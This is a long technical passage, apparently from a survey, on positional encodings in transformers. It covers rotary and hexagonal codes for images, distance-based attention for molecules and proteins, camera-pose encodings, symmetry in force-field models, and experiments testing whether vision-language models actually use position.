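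Chu and colleagues also argue that axis-wise codes track Manhattan distance, while hexagonal ones track Euclidean distance. They built idealised populations of cells and compared distances in the code with distances in the plane. The relative error of the band cells was 0.080 for Manhattan distance and 0.224 for Euclidean distance. For the grid cells, it was 0.326 for Manhattan and 0.180 for Euclidean.

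The Manhattan distance found for band cells comes from how the comparison measured distance in the code. For grid cells, Chu and colleagues used the Euclidean distance between the full vectors. For band cells, they computed the Euclidean distance within the x block and within the y block, then added the two. Over short offsets, each block's distance is roughly a constant c times the offset along its axis. For the offset (0.3, 0.4), adding the blocks' distances therefore gives about 0.7c, which is c times the Manhattan distance. Treating the blocks as one vector, as with the grid cells, would give about √(0.3² + 0.4²)c = 0.5c, which is c times the Euclidean distance.

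No code can have a Euclidean code distance proportional to Manhattan distance on a grid. If one did, with the codes of adjacent cells a distance c apart, the codes of (0, 0) and (1, 1) would be 2c apart. The codes of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each be at distance c from both, so each would lie exactly halfway between them. The codes of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would then be identical, although they should be 2c apart. The squared code distance can be proportional to Manhattan distance, but only if each block's squared distance grows linearly.

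Attention uses dot products, which add the squared distances of the blocks, so an axis-wise code with the same frequencies on both axes is nearly Euclidean at short range. At longer range it fits neither measure, as seen in the comparison of the offset (3, 4) with cells in the same row.

A second experiment by Chu and colleagues avoids the problem of adding blocks. They trained small networks to turn coordinates into vectors, so that the ordinary distance between the vectors for two nearby points matched either the Euclidean or the Manhattan distance between those points. In ten paired runs, the Euclidean target produced more grid-like units and the Manhattan target produced more band-like ones. This is fair evidence that the target affects the kind of code a network learns, but it doesn't show that an axis-wise code measures Manhattan distance.

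### Giving up strict dependence on offsets

With all these rotary codes, position affects the score only through the offset between two tokens. Van de Geijn and colleagues question whether vision models need that property.

A general rotary code multiplies the query or key at (x, y) by the rotation exp(A_x x + A_y y), where A_x and A_y are matrices that generate rotations and exp is the matrix exponential. For the attention score to depend only on the offset between two positions, the generators must commute, meaning A_x A_y = A_y A_x. Commuting generators share a basis in which both split into rotations of separate coordinate pairs. Each pair then turns by an angle of the form λ_x x + λ_y y, and the learned query and key matrices can absorb the change of basis. The result is RoPE-Mixed. The simplex and hexagonal codes are special cases with fixed frequencies, so RoPE-Mixed could learn anything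 they can express.

Spherical RoPE breaks the rule on purpose. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys in threes, rotates each triple about one axis by ωy, and then about another by ωx. Rotations about different axes do not commute, so the score depends on the column offset but on both row numbers separately. For instance, let a query and a key both equal (0, 1, 0) and lie in row y, Δ columns apart. Their score is

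cos²(ωy) cos(ωΔ) + sin²(ωy)

In row 0 this is cos(ωΔ). In a row where ωy is 90 degrees, it is 1 however far apart the tokens are.

This apparent defect did no visible harm. On ImageNet, averaged over three runs, fixed Spherical RoPE scored 76.4%, 0.8 points above fixed axis-wise encoding. With learned frequencies, Spherical RoPE and RoPE-Mixed both scored 77.4%, and axis-wise encoding scored 75.7%. On CIFAR-100, RoPE-Mixed scored slightly higher than Spherical RoPE, 74.7% against 74.1%. Spherical RoPE also held up best on images larger than those in training, where many researchers expected dependence on offsets to help most.

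Van de Geijn and colleagues tested two other cases where strict dependence on offsets might matter. The first used a fifth of CIFAR-100, since a built-in symmetry should help most when data are scarce. Learned Spherical RoPE scored 57.2% and RoPE-Mixed 56.9%, in one run each. In the second, a task that labels every pixel, both reached an overlap of 0.50, compared with 0.47 for axis-wise encoding. The researchers conclude that slanted directions matter more than strict dependence on offsets.

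The evidence supports that conclusion for images of this size. Offsets may still matter, since a model with Spherical RoPE can learn to depend on them approximately, and low frequencies make its rotations nearly commute. The model's access to row numbers might also help directly, because photographs tend to have sky at the top and their subject near the middle. Van de Geijn and colleagues limit their claim to vision, where their grids had about 14 patches per side. In a language model with a context of 100,000 tokens, small departures from offset dependence could add up.

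### Choosing a code

For classifying photographs at a fixed size, the choice of rotary code changes accuracy by a point or two at most. An axis-wise code is a reasonable default, especially if the model must stay compatible with a pretrained language model. RoPE-Mixed is the safest upgrade when training from scratch, since it includes the axis-wise code as a special case and improved most detection and labelling results. Fixed, evenly spread directions make more sense when the model will process much larger images than it trained on, but only in combination with a method such as YaRN. In a volume, four tetrahedral directions are not enough for an isotropic kernel, which needs more directions or different rotations across heads.

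Slanted directions are less useful when the data have natural axes. Encodings that kept the coordinates separate worked better for street scans at coarse resolution and for the edges of boxes on a screen.

Some tasks depend on absolute position, which a code based only on offsets does not supply. A task is of this kind if moving the whole scene a few patches would change the correct answer. In Tongji-Palm, software had already aligned each image to fixed landmarks on the hand, so a given patch always shows the same part of the palm. The learned table beat every rotary code there. It also won on EuroSAT, which Chu and colleagues likewise attribute to absolute position, citing the fixed scale of satellite images. That explanation is weaker, because a fixed scale does not give any particular meaning to the top-left corner of a field or forest.

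A learned table of position codes can also be trained to reflect distance. Chu and colleagues added a training penalty that pulls the distances between the codes of nearby patches towards the Euclidean distances between the patches themselves. Accuracy rose by 1.85 points on CIFAR-100, 1.50 on OCTMNIST and 0.32 on Tongji-Palm, but fell by 2.63 on fingerprints and 0.55 on EuroSAT.

Combining a table with rotary encoding is often a good compromise. Heo and colleagues found that adding a table to RoPE-Mixed raised accuracy from 55.7% to 58.5% on images 96 pixels wide, where the table alone scored 35.4%. It also raised pixel labelling scores by 0.4 to 0.5 points. However, it lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 78.5% on images 512 pixels wide and lowered object detection scores by 0.1 points.

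## Supplying coordinates and distances in three dimensions

Atoms, laser-scanned points and cameras can be anywhere in space, so there are no grid cells to number. Their coordinates are usually part of the data, and the simplest approach is to include them in the tokens. Rotary codes also accept continuous coordinates, as in nD-RoPE's point-cloud tests, but their sines and cosines only approximate distance. Raw coordinates represent it exactly, because the distance between two coordinate vectors is the distance between the points. However, this distance is difficult to use in attention, which compares tokens by dot products.

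### Turning a dot product into a distance

For two points x and y, expanding the square gives

|x − y|² = |x|² − 2x·y + |y|²

and therefore

−|x − y|² = 2x·y − |x|² − |y|²

The dot product x·y is the only term that involves both points, so attention can compute the whole expression if each token contains its coordinates, its squared length and a constant 1. Let the query and key be

query: (2βx, −β|x|², −β),  key: (y, 1, |y|²)

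where β is a positive number set by the learned matrices, which can also absorb the usual division by √d. The dot product of query and key is −β|x − y|². Softmax raises e to this power, so each key's weight is proportional to exp(−β|x − y|²), a Gaussian of the distance. A larger β gives a narrower Gaussian.

If a query is at the origin and the only keys are at (1, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 3), the keys are 3 and 5 units away. The dot product x·y is 0 for both keys, so coordinates alone would give them equal weight. Their squared lengths are 9 and 25. Multiplying these by −β, with β = 0.1, gives scores of −0.9 and −2.5, and the resulting weights are 0.83 and 0.17.

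Moving all three points 10 units along the first axis should not change the attention weights. The query is now at (10, 0, 0) and the keys are at (11, 2, 2) and (14, 0, 3). The term 2x·y is 220 for the nearer key and 280 for the farther one, so without the squared lengths the farther key would get more weight. Subtracting the keys' squared lengths, 129 and 205, leaves 91 and 75. The difference is 16, as before, so the weights are the same. The remaining term, |x|² = 100, is equal for every key and cancels in softmax.

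The identity is exact, but computing it may introduce rounding error. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the numbers between 8,192 and 16,384 are 64 apart. At 100 units from the origin, where squared lengths are about 10,000, rounding could hide the difference between 9 and 25. Centring the points on the origin first reduces this error.

A head that uses only these features can also centre its Gaussian at a fixed offset from the query, or favour distant points by reversing the sign of β. It can't favour a shell of points 5 units away in all directions, because its score either only rises or only falls with distance from the centre.

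Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, use the same identity to suggest how several heads could imitate a force law. For example,

1/r² = ∫ exp(−r²t) dt,  with t from 0 to infinity

so a weighted sum of Gaussians of different widths can approximate 1/r² over a limited range. They offer this as intuition and not as a rigorous proof. One gap is that softmax divides each head's Gaussian by a total that differs from atom to atom.

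### How normalisation supplies the squared length

Many models receive only coordinates, without squared lengths. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (Ellmen, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that the normalisation step before attention can approximate the missing squared lengths.

In one dimension, suppose a linear layer turns the coordinate x into (x, −x, 1, −1). The mean of these numbers is 0, so normalisation only divides them by their spread, √((1 + x²)/2). The constant 1 becomes √2/√(1 + x²), which is about √2(1 − x²/2) when x is small and so contains the square of x. The dot product of two normalised codes is

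4(1 + x₁x₂)/√((1 + x₁²)(1 + x₂²)) ≈ 4 − 2(x₁ − x₂)²

The approximation is close for coordinates of 0.1 and 0.3, giving 3.920 against an exact value of 3.927, but poor for 1 and 3, giving −4 against 3.58. The exact expression equals 4 cos(arctan x₁ − arctan x₂), so normalisation maps the line onto half a circle. Like the other fixed-length codes, this code compresses long distances.

Shrinking all the coordinates keeps them in the range where the approximation works, and larger query and key weights can restore the scale. Some newer feed-forward layers can compute squares exactly. For example, a gated unit called ReGLU can output x · max(0, x), and adding the same function of −x gives x² for every x.

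Ellmen and colleagues first tested the idea on random points. They trained a three-layer transformer to make one head's unnormalised attention proportional to exp(−dᵖ), where d is distance, and tried values of p from 0.5 to 4. The error was lowest at p = 2, where the function is Gaussian.

They also varied the size of the heads. To measure distance well between points in n dimensions, a head needed n + 2 numbers in each query and key, or five in ordinary space, the same as in the exact construction. The experiment evaluated attention before softmax. In an ordinary layer, softmax cancels |x|², so four numbers are enough for points in space.

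A network can learn distances that hold only for the orientations it has seen. When Ellmen and colleagues trained a model on the raw coordinates of just 100 structures, it overfitted badly. When they rotated each structure at random every time they loaded it, the training and validation errors were almost equal. With or without these random rotations in training, the validation error was close to the average difference between the model's predictions for rotated copies of the same structure, so most of the remaining error came from imperfect rotation symmetry.

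### Attention in models of proteins and molecules

Ellmen and colleagues then trained two six-layer transformers on about 36,000 protein chains to fill in hidden amino acids, the units that make up each chain. One model received each amino acid's type and position in the chain. The other also received its 3D coordinates, which were centred, randomly rotated and passed through a linear layer. After 100 passes through the data, training perplexity was 6.5 with coordinates and 11.9 without. The model with coordinates recovered about 38% of hidden amino acids, compared with about 23% for the other model.

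These scores show that coordinates are useful, but possibly for reasons unrelated to distance. To isolate distance, Ellmen and colleagues gave every amino acid the same type and place in the chain, then measured average attention between pairs. In the model with coordinates, attention in the early layers fell with distance, roughly as a Gaussian. The Gaussians were wider in later layers, and the effect was weak in the last few. The model without coordinates showed no such pattern.

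Coordinates also helped predict what a protein does. After further training for this task, average precision was 0.566 with coordinates and 0.381 without. DeepFRI, a graph network designed for protein structures, scored 0.446, although it used a language model trained on about 10 million sequences.

Kreiman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger model, with a billion parameters, trained to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The model is a standard language-model transformer without position embeddings, and its tokens contain coordinates and atom types. Average attention fell with distance r, roughly as 1/r² in the early layers and 1/r in later ones, then levelled off beyond about 20 ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre), where training examples were rare.

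Individual heads varied more than this average suggests. One attended almost entirely to the nearest atom, another's attention peaked at about 5 Å, and a third gave more attention to atoms farther away. The head with the 5 Å peak must use features computed by earlier layers, because a head that uses only coordinates and squared lengths could not produce that peak.

To check whether attention weights reflect how energy falls with distance, Kreiman and colleagues trained small models on artificial energies that fell as 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴. The exponents fitted to the attention weights increased with the true exponents. More data and larger models brought the fitted values closer to the true ones, but they remained somewhat too low.

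### Adding a bias for each pair

Another way to supply distance is to add a table of biases B to the attention scores, as ALiBi does for words. In three dimensions, each entry can be a learned function of the distance between two tokens, so a single head can favour any range of distances, including a shell around a token. Rotating or reflecting a molecule doesn't change these distances, so a model with no other spatial input can't distinguish a molecule from its mirror image. This is correct for predicting energy, which is the same for both, but not for predicting a drug's effects in the body, which can differ between mirror images.

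The main cost is memory, because B has n² entries per head. In *FlashBias*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) avoid storing the table when the bias is a squared distance. They split it into extra query and key numbers, using the same identity as above. The result is exact, and it lets the model use the fast attention routines already available for GPUs. They tested it on a transformer that predicts physical quantities around a moving car, with a learned weight on each token's distance bias. Training on one 40-gigabyte GPU needed the following memory:

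| Points | Full bias table | Split into queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 12.8 GB | 1.46 GB |
| 16,384 | out of memory | 2.02 GB |
| 32,186 | out of memory | 2.97 GB |

At 8,192 points, the split version was also more than three times as fast. This saving depends on using squared distances. In three dimensions, a table of squared distances has rank at most 5, however many points there are. A table of unsquared distances between n different points has rank n, so no fixed number of extra features can reproduce it exactly for every n.

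AlphaFold 3 is Google DeepMind's model of protein and molecular structure. According to Ellmen and colleagues, its structure module receives linearly embedded coordinates and adds a bias learned from a pair representation, which stores a vector for each pair of tokens. These vectors can describe relations other than distance, but their number again grows with n².

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of such biases in Protenix, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3. For a protein with 1,218 tokens, removing the bias from the part of the model that builds the pair representation cut its running time from 26.2 to 18.8 seconds, but also lowered the structure's predicted quality score from 0.95 to 0.17. The trained model therefore depends heavily on its pair bias, although a model trained without one might have learned to compensate. Approximating the bias with two small networks cut the time from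 26.2 to 20.9 seconds and memory use from 18.7 to 10.4 GB, while the score stayed at 0.95.

### Building rotations into the layers

A distance bias makes attention weights independent of orientation, but some outputs, such as the force on each atom in a molecule, should rotate with the input. SE(3)-Transformers, which Fuchs and colleagues introduced in 2020, guarantee this for every rotation and shift in space, which together form the group SE(3). They combine attention weights that don't depend on orientation with features that rotate with the molecule.

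Models with this guarantee need a lot of computing resources. Ellmen and colleagues point out that these models store features for the connections between points, and the number of connections grows with n² if every point connects to every other. Designers therefore usually connect each point only to its nearest neighbours, which limits how far information can travel in one layer.

*Platonic Transformers* (Islam, Anand and colleagues, 2026) keeps compute at the level of a standard transformer by guaranteeing equivariance for only a finite set of rotations. The smallest set it uses in three dimensions contains the 12 rotations that leave a regular tetrahedron looking the same: no turn, eight turns of 120 degrees and three of 180 degrees. The cube gives 24 rotations and the icosahedron 60.

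The model describes every position in 12 coordinate frames, one for each rotation, and gives each frame its own attention heads. All frames use the same rotary frequencies. The linear layers can mix features from different frames, but their weights depend only on the rotation between the frames. Turning the input by one of the 12 rotations therefore moves each result to another frame without otherwise changing it. For the same total width, the amount of computation is unchanged, and sharing weights divides the number of parameters in each linear layer by 12.

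The model has to learn how to handle other rotations, such as a turn of 10 degrees. Islam and colleagues isolated the effect of the symmetry by comparing 12 frames with a single frame, which gives an ordinary rotary transformer:

| Task | One frame | 12 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Valid generated molecules | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Stable generated molecules | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Error on protein motion, backbone atoms | 2.11 | 1.80 |
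| Error on protein motion, all atoms | 2.60 | 2.36 |
| Accuracy on scanned objects | 83.7% | 86.1% |

The gains are consistent. The scanned objects all stand upright, so that task doesn't require rotation symmetry. Sharing weights across frames probably still helps because similar shapes can appear at different angles within an object.

### Relating cameras that move apart

Models that process several views of a scene, or generate video along a chosen camera path, need to relate patches seen by different cameras. *RayRoPE* (2026) describes a series of encodings that put each camera's pose (its location and orientation) into attention as a 4 by 4 matrix. CaPE applies copies of this matrix to queries and keys, so that scores depend only on the cameras' relative pose. GTA adds rotary encoding for the patch's place in the image and also transforms the values. PRoPE includes the camera's internal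 properties, such as its focal length.

Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MeRoPE*, identify a problem with these matrices. Let t be the displacement from the query's camera to the key's, and R their relative rotation. Split four coordinates of the query into a 3D vector u and a number h, and the key's into u′ and h′. Their contribution to the score is

u·(Ru′) + h′(u·t) + hh′

The middle term grows in proportion to the distance between the cameras. If u has length 1 and points along t, and h′ = 1, the term is 2 for cameras 2 metres apart and 100 for cameras 100 metres apart. A term that large can outweigh the rest of the score. In a trained driving model with a related encoding called UCPE, Qiao and colleagues found that attention moved towards distant early frames as the car travelled, although recent frames showed more of the current scene.

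The Gaussian score −β|x − y|² is also unbounded, but it always decreases with distance, so distant tokens receive less weight. The camera term can be positive or negative, depending on the contents and the direction of travel.

MeRoPE replaces the growing term with rotary encoding. It measures the displacement in metres along the query camera's three axes and rotates pairs of features by angles proportional to each component. Four wavelengths between 0.5 and 200 metres cover short and long movements. Because rotations preserve vector length, the score stays bounded at any distance. Other features encode the relative directions of the two patches' lines of sight and where a point on one line could appear from the other camera.

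Ordinary rotary encoding transforms each query and key once, using only its own position. Qiao and colleagues prove that no such method can represent camera movement if each camera's matrix depends continuously on its own pose, preserves lengths, and gives scores that depend only on relative pose. Under these conditions, the matrices must act as rotary encoding with a finite set of frequency vectors when the cameras move without turning. Turning the cameras turns these vectors, so the set must stay the same under every rotation. No finite set of nonzero vectors does, which is also why an exactly isotropic kernel is impossible. Every frequency vector must therefore be zero, and the encoding ignores movement.

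Platonic Transformers avoid the obstacle by requiring symmetry under only a finite set of rotations, which can leave a finite set of nonzero vectors unchanged. Pose matrices avoid it by allowing lengths to change. MeRoPE instead encodes the keys and values again for each query camera. One camera-attention block took 12.5 milliseconds with MeRoPE, compared with 5.0 with UCPE, and used three times as much memory. These blocks are a small part of a video model, so generating video was only 5.9% slower.

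On nuScenes, a set of driving videos, MeRoPE had the lowest combined error in camera motion, at 2.32, compared with 2.45 for UCPE. Another encoding, URoPE, had a lower translation error, at 2.67% compared with MeRoPE's 2.84%. MeRoPE's advantage over UCPE was larger on PanShot, which includes wide-angle and fisheye lenses. With movements supplied at their physical scale, MeRoPE's translation error was 12.7 and UCPE's was 17.9, though UCPE was slightly better on rotation.

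The nuScenes model clearly uses the displacement code, since removing it raised the combined error from 2.32 to 3.66, but the tests don't measure whether generated cameras travel the right number of metres. A single video doesn't determine a scene's absolute scale, so the evaluation either rescales each path before comparing it with the instructions or compares only its direction. A camera that followed a path of the right shape but moved half as far as instructed would get the same score as one that moved the full distance.

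### Whether symmetry has to be built in

Researchers disagree about whether a model of atoms should have rotation symmetry in its architecture or learn it from data. Much of the recent evidence comes from OMol25, a large collection of molecules with energies and forces from quantum-mechanical calculations. A common baseline is eSEN, a graph network with built-in rotation symmetry. Two groups compared transformers with small versions of eSEN, using the same four-million-structure training set within each comparison:

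| Study | Model | Energy error (meV) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreiman and colleagues | eSEN | 129.8 | 13.0 |
| | Plain transformer | 118.0 | 18.4 |
| Islam and colleagues | eSEN | 107.8 | 12.6 |
| | Platonic Transformer, 12 frames | 63.8 | 9.3 |

The two studies report different results for eSEN, so errors are comparable only within each study. Kreiman and colleagues trained a plain transformer and eSEN with about the same amount of computation. The transformer predicted energy more accurately and ran faster, despite having a billion parameters compared with eSEN's six million. But its force errors were 41% larger, and forces determine how atoms move in a simulation.

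The transformer's larger force errors did not ruin short simulations. For ten molecules, it reproduced the distribution of distances between atoms more closely than eSEN did, with a larger model as the reference. Energy drifted when the transformer predicted forces directly, but further training with forces calculated from the predicted energy stopped the drift in a test on five molecules.

Kreiman and colleagues also measured how well the plain transformer had learned rotation symmetry from randomly rotated examples. They compared the forces it predicted for a rotated molecule with the forces it predicted for the original molecule, rotated the same way. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. A similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so the model learned the symmetry well but not exactly.

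The strongest evidence for building symmetry in comes from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four kinds of graph network at many sizes and fitted a curve in which error is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation. A larger γ means that extra computation helps more:

| Network | How it represents geometry | γ | Error reduction from 10 times the computation |
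|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | relative positions, no built-in rotation symmetry | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | vectors that rotate with the input | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | higher-order features that rotate with the input | 0.40 | 60% |

If these trends continued, the advantage of symmetry would grow with scale. Training on randomly rotated molecules prevented overfitting when data were scarce but left the unconstrained network's γ at about 0.14. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry didn't change γ either.

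The four networks differ in more than symmetry, however. GemNet-OC combines information from four atoms at a time, which may explain part of its lead over EGNN. In a more controlled comparison within eSEN, raising the order of its rotating features from 2 to 4 also increased γ. The results don't directly cover plain transformers, which Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out because training became unstable at larger sizes.

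The plain transformer's competitive energy errors show that a model can learn much of the geometry without built-in symmetry. But Kreiman and colleagues' comparison may understate what eSEN could do with the same amount of computation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the best model size grows with the amount of training data, so an eSEN with more than six million parameters might have used that computation better.

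The comparison between one frame and 12 favours built-in symmetry at equal compute. It is more informative than the Platonic Transformer's lead over eSEN, because both of those models have built-in symmetry. Islam and colleagues caution that such gaps often shrink as models grow, whereas in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's graph networks the gap widened. Training one-frame and 12-frame transformers on OMol25 at a range of sizes would test whether the gap shrinks or widens for transformers.

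For now, a finite set of frames is a sensible choice for molecules, since it improved results without adding computation. Anyone using a plain transformer should at least centre the coordinates and randomly rotate the training examples. When direction has meaning, as with gravity in a street scene, forcing the output to ignore orientation would discard useful information.

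## Testing whether a trained model uses distance

An encoding's formula shows what distance information a model receives, but training determines how much of it affects the model's answers. A model may ignore accurate position codes, or answer spatial questions correctly by guessing from how scenes are usually arranged. Six tests help tell these cases apart, starting with the attention layers and ending with the answers.

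### Permuting tokens with the encoding switched off

The proof of permutation equivariance makes an exact prediction, which a short program can check:

1. Switch off the encoding. Set any added position table to zero, give every token the same rotary coordinates, and set relative biases to zero.
2. Run the model on an image and save the output for each token.
3. Shuffle the tokens after the model has turned the patches into vectors, run it again, and put the outputs back in their original order.
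4. Compare the two sets of outputs.

With the positional encoding removed, shuffling the input tokens should only change the order of the outputs. Once they are back in their original order, they should match the outputs from the unshuffled input to many decimal places in double precision. If they don't, something else is giving the model position information, such as a causal mask, an attention window, an overlapping convolution or zero padding.

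The next step is to switch the encoding back on and shuffle the contents again, leaving each position code at its place in the grid. The outputs should now differ. If the codes instead move with the tokens, as they did in Xu and colleagues' shuffling experiments, the outputs will match even if the model relies heavily on position.

Permutations that preserve distance give more information than random ones. Moving whole patches by a quarter turn of a square grid preserves every distance between them. If the encoding depends only on distance, the outputs will move with the patches and otherwise stay the same. With a rotary encoding, adding 5 to every coordinate should not change the outputs, because the offsets between positions stay the same. A learned position table will usually fail both checks.

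A change in the outputs shows only that position affects them, since even a table of random vectors would produce one.

A useful companion test is to give the encoder a blank image, so that every patch is the same. If the encoder adds a position table to its tokens, the output tokens still differ from place to place. A purely rotary encoder produces identical output tokens, because rotary encoding changes only the attention weights, and a weighted average of identical values is the same whatever the weights are.

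*Replay Before You Reply* (2026) gives vision-language models an extra image to use as scratch space. How much a plain image helps seems to depend on how the model's encoder represents position. Plain white or yellow images raised scores by 31.7 to 35.8 points on models whose encoders add a position table, but by at most 2.2 points on three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoder uses only rotary encoding. Noise images, which produce distinct tokens, did help Qwen2.5-VL. These results fit the explanation that the extra image helps when its tokens differ from one another, but confirming it would require editing the tokens directly.

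### Plotting similarity against offset

The second test measures how well the codes preserve distance. For a learned table, it subtracts the average code from each code, computes the dot product of every pair, and averages the results over pairs that share an offset. On a 14 by 14 grid, 126 pairs have the offset (5, 0) and 110 have the offset (3, 4). A plot of these averages shows the similarity kernel. An isotropic kernel has circular contour lines, whereas an axis-wise code produces a cross.

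Variation with direction can be measured as the spread in similarity among offsets of equal length, divided by the drop in similarity from zero offset. Chu and colleagues divided by the average similarity instead, which makes any encoding with many low frequencies look more even across directions than it is.

The plain kernel reveals little about a trained rotary head, so it is better to plot scores from real queries and keys. We record these before rotation, pair queries from one image with keys from another, and calculate each pair's score at every offset. The average score at each offset shows which offsets get higher scores regardless of content. We use different images because neighbouring patches in one photograph tend to look alike, so attention could fall with distance even if the head did not use position. Ellmen and colleagues avoided the same problem in proteins by making all the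 amino acids identical before plotting attention against distance.

The average can hide preferences that depend on content, such as a head that attends to the left from one kind of patch and to the right from another. In later layers, the queries and keys may also contain position information that earlier layers added. Finally, the plot describes a signal inside the model, which may not affect the answer.

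### Shuffling patches, or only their codes

Shuffling the image tests the whole model. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues popularized this test in 2021 with *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, which reported that Vision Transformers kept more of their accuracy on shuffled photographs than comparable convolutional networks did. The cuts should follow the model's patch boundaries, because otherwise the shuffle also changes what is inside the patches.

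A small loss of accuracy after shuffling the patches is hard to interpret, because classifying photographs requires little spatial information. A large loss shows that the model uses arrangement, but arrangement includes continuous edges, adjacency and order as well as distance. Two restricted shuffles can test short and long distances separately. If the grid is divided into 2-by-2 blocks, shuffling the patches inside each block moves a patch by at most about 1.4 patch widths. Shuffling whole blocks preserves the distances inside them and changes most of the others.

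A more precise version leaves the pixels alone and moves only the codes. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, mirrored the encoder's horizontal positions, so that a patch in column w of a grid W columns wide got the code for column W − 1 − w. They then asked which of two objects was on the left and compared the answers with those for an image that really was flipped:

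| Model | Agreement before mirroring | Agreement after mirroring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 89.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8% | 84.3% |

In most cases, changing the encoder's position codes was enough to reverse left and right. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect came mainly from the last of the four encoder blocks that attend to the whole image.

These questions have only two possible answers, so any disturbance that changes an answer looks like a reversal. Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore tried random permutations of the columns on questions where they could locate both objects. Permutations that kept the objects in the same order changed 19–50% of the answers, depending on the model, while those that reversed them changed 60–74%. Mirroring the columns changed 84–96%. The models use the order of the columns, but scrambling the codes also causes other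 errors.

Mirroring preserves every distance, so this experiment tests direction and cannot show whether a model uses distance. A similar experiment could test distance by halving the horizontal coordinates in a rotary encoder, which would give two objects eight columns apart the codes of objects four columns apart. If the model uses those codes to judge distance, its answers should move towards the ones it gives when the objects really are four columns apart. The experiment would again need random changes of similar size as a control.

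### Shuffling tokens between the encoder and the language model

In a vision-language model, tokens can also change places after the image encoder has finished. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did this with LLaVA 1.5 7B, which passes 576 image tokens to its language model. Accuracy hardly changed:

| Benchmark | Points lost by shuffling | Accuracy before shuffling |
|---|---|---|
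| GQA | 2.74 | 61.4% |
| VQAv2 | 0.85 | 78.2% |
| CV-Bench 2D | 0.33 | 56.6% |
| POPE | 0.20 | 87.3% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the language model treats an image largely as a "bag of tokens". They attribute this to the large norms, or lengths, of the image tokens, which ranged from about 10 to 1,000 across 5,000 photographs, compared with about 0.3 to 1 for text tokens. Longer queries and keys produce larger attention scores, and Qi and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns during training to scale down the scores for image tokens. Because the rotary encoding acts through those scores, this also reduces its effect.

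This argument assumes that a long token directly produces a large score, which is doubtful because LLaVA's language model rescales every token to a standard size before computing queries and keys. Length could still matter through the residual connections, because adding a vector of length 1 to a token of length 100 turns the token by at most 0.6 degrees. The early layers may therefore be unable to add much position information to image tokens.

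To test their explanation, Qi and colleagues retrained the model with image tokens scaled to match the norms of text tokens. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.3% on their own set of spatial questions and from 56.6% to 59.9% on CV-Bench 2D. Adding features from earlier encoder layers raised accuracy on their own set further, to 64.8%, but lowered it on CV-Bench 2D to 58.7%. The norms may therefore be part of the problem, but the added features produced the larger gain on the spatial set.

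The shuffle result also has a simpler explanation. LLaVA's encoder has its own position table, so each token may already contain information about where in the image it came from. Shuffling the tokens after encoding would change their order but not that information.

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues is consistent with this. They averaged the 576 tokens into fewer and fewer, retraining the model each time, until a single token represented the whole image. The largest drop in score on any of three benchmarks was 8.5 points. An average does not depend on the order of its terms, so any information about layout in the single token must have come from the contents of the original tokens. The result could also mean that the benchmarks require little knowledge of layout, and Qi and colleagues consider both possibilities.

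The benchmarks seem to be part of the reason. Cui, Yang and colleagues report that the same shuffle sharply lowers LLaVA's accuracy on Qi and colleagues' synthetic images, which offer no clues from typical scenes. If so, the language model does use the positions of its image tokens when no other clues are available.

Changing the order of tokens is different from changing their positional encodings. *Random Wins All* (2026) describes training LLaVA with its image tokens in random order at every layer of the language model, while each token kept the encoding for its original position. Scores improved on every benchmark tested. A causal language model therefore doesn't need a fixed reading order for images, at least if it can adapt during training.

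### Position already written into the tokens

Editing the tokens directly can show whether the encoder has stored position in them. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) edited tokens in five models from three families in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*. Their simplest images contain three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model has to name, for example, the colour of the square to the left of the green one.

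The researchers first trained linear probes on the encoder's output for tokens that contained squares. The probes identified a square's place in the row almost perfectly. When they applied the same probes to the empty background, the predictions formed strips through the squares, so background tokens also contained information about the layout.

The next experiment tested whether the language model uses this information. Cui, Prakash and colleagues took tokens from a second image, in which the same colours had swapped sides, and put them into the first image so that the colours stayed in place but the position information was reversed. Replacing whole strips of tokens, including the background, made Qwen2-VL-7B choose the square on the wrong side, but replacing only the squares' tokens did not reliably change its answer. An experiment that moves only the objects' tokens can therefore miss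 most of the position signal.

The researchers removed the encoder's position information to test what the language model could do alone. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the middle of an image, and took the background tokens from an empty image. Accuracy fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% in Gemma-3-4B. Guessing would give 33%. The remaining accuracy came from the language model, which computed the order of the squares in its middle layers.

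Cui, Yang and colleagues reached the same conclusion by another method. They first kept the encoder's codes intact and mirrored the horizontal positions inside the language model. Among left-right answers that had been correct for both the original and the flipped image, at most 2.8% changed. When they removed the encoder's horizontal code, accuracy on left-right questions fell to 48–50%. Mirroring the order and positions in the language model then changed about 30% of the few answers that still followed the image. The language model's own positions seem to serve mainly as a backup.

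Pixtral-12B is an exception. Its encoder's tokens had no transferable order signal, and its language model appeared to construct the order itself in layers 8 to 17. Pixtral also named the right square only 55% of the time, compared with at least 98% for the other four models. Qi and colleagues' shuffle might therefore affect Pixtral much more than LLaVA, and a result from one vision-language model should not be generalized to all of them.

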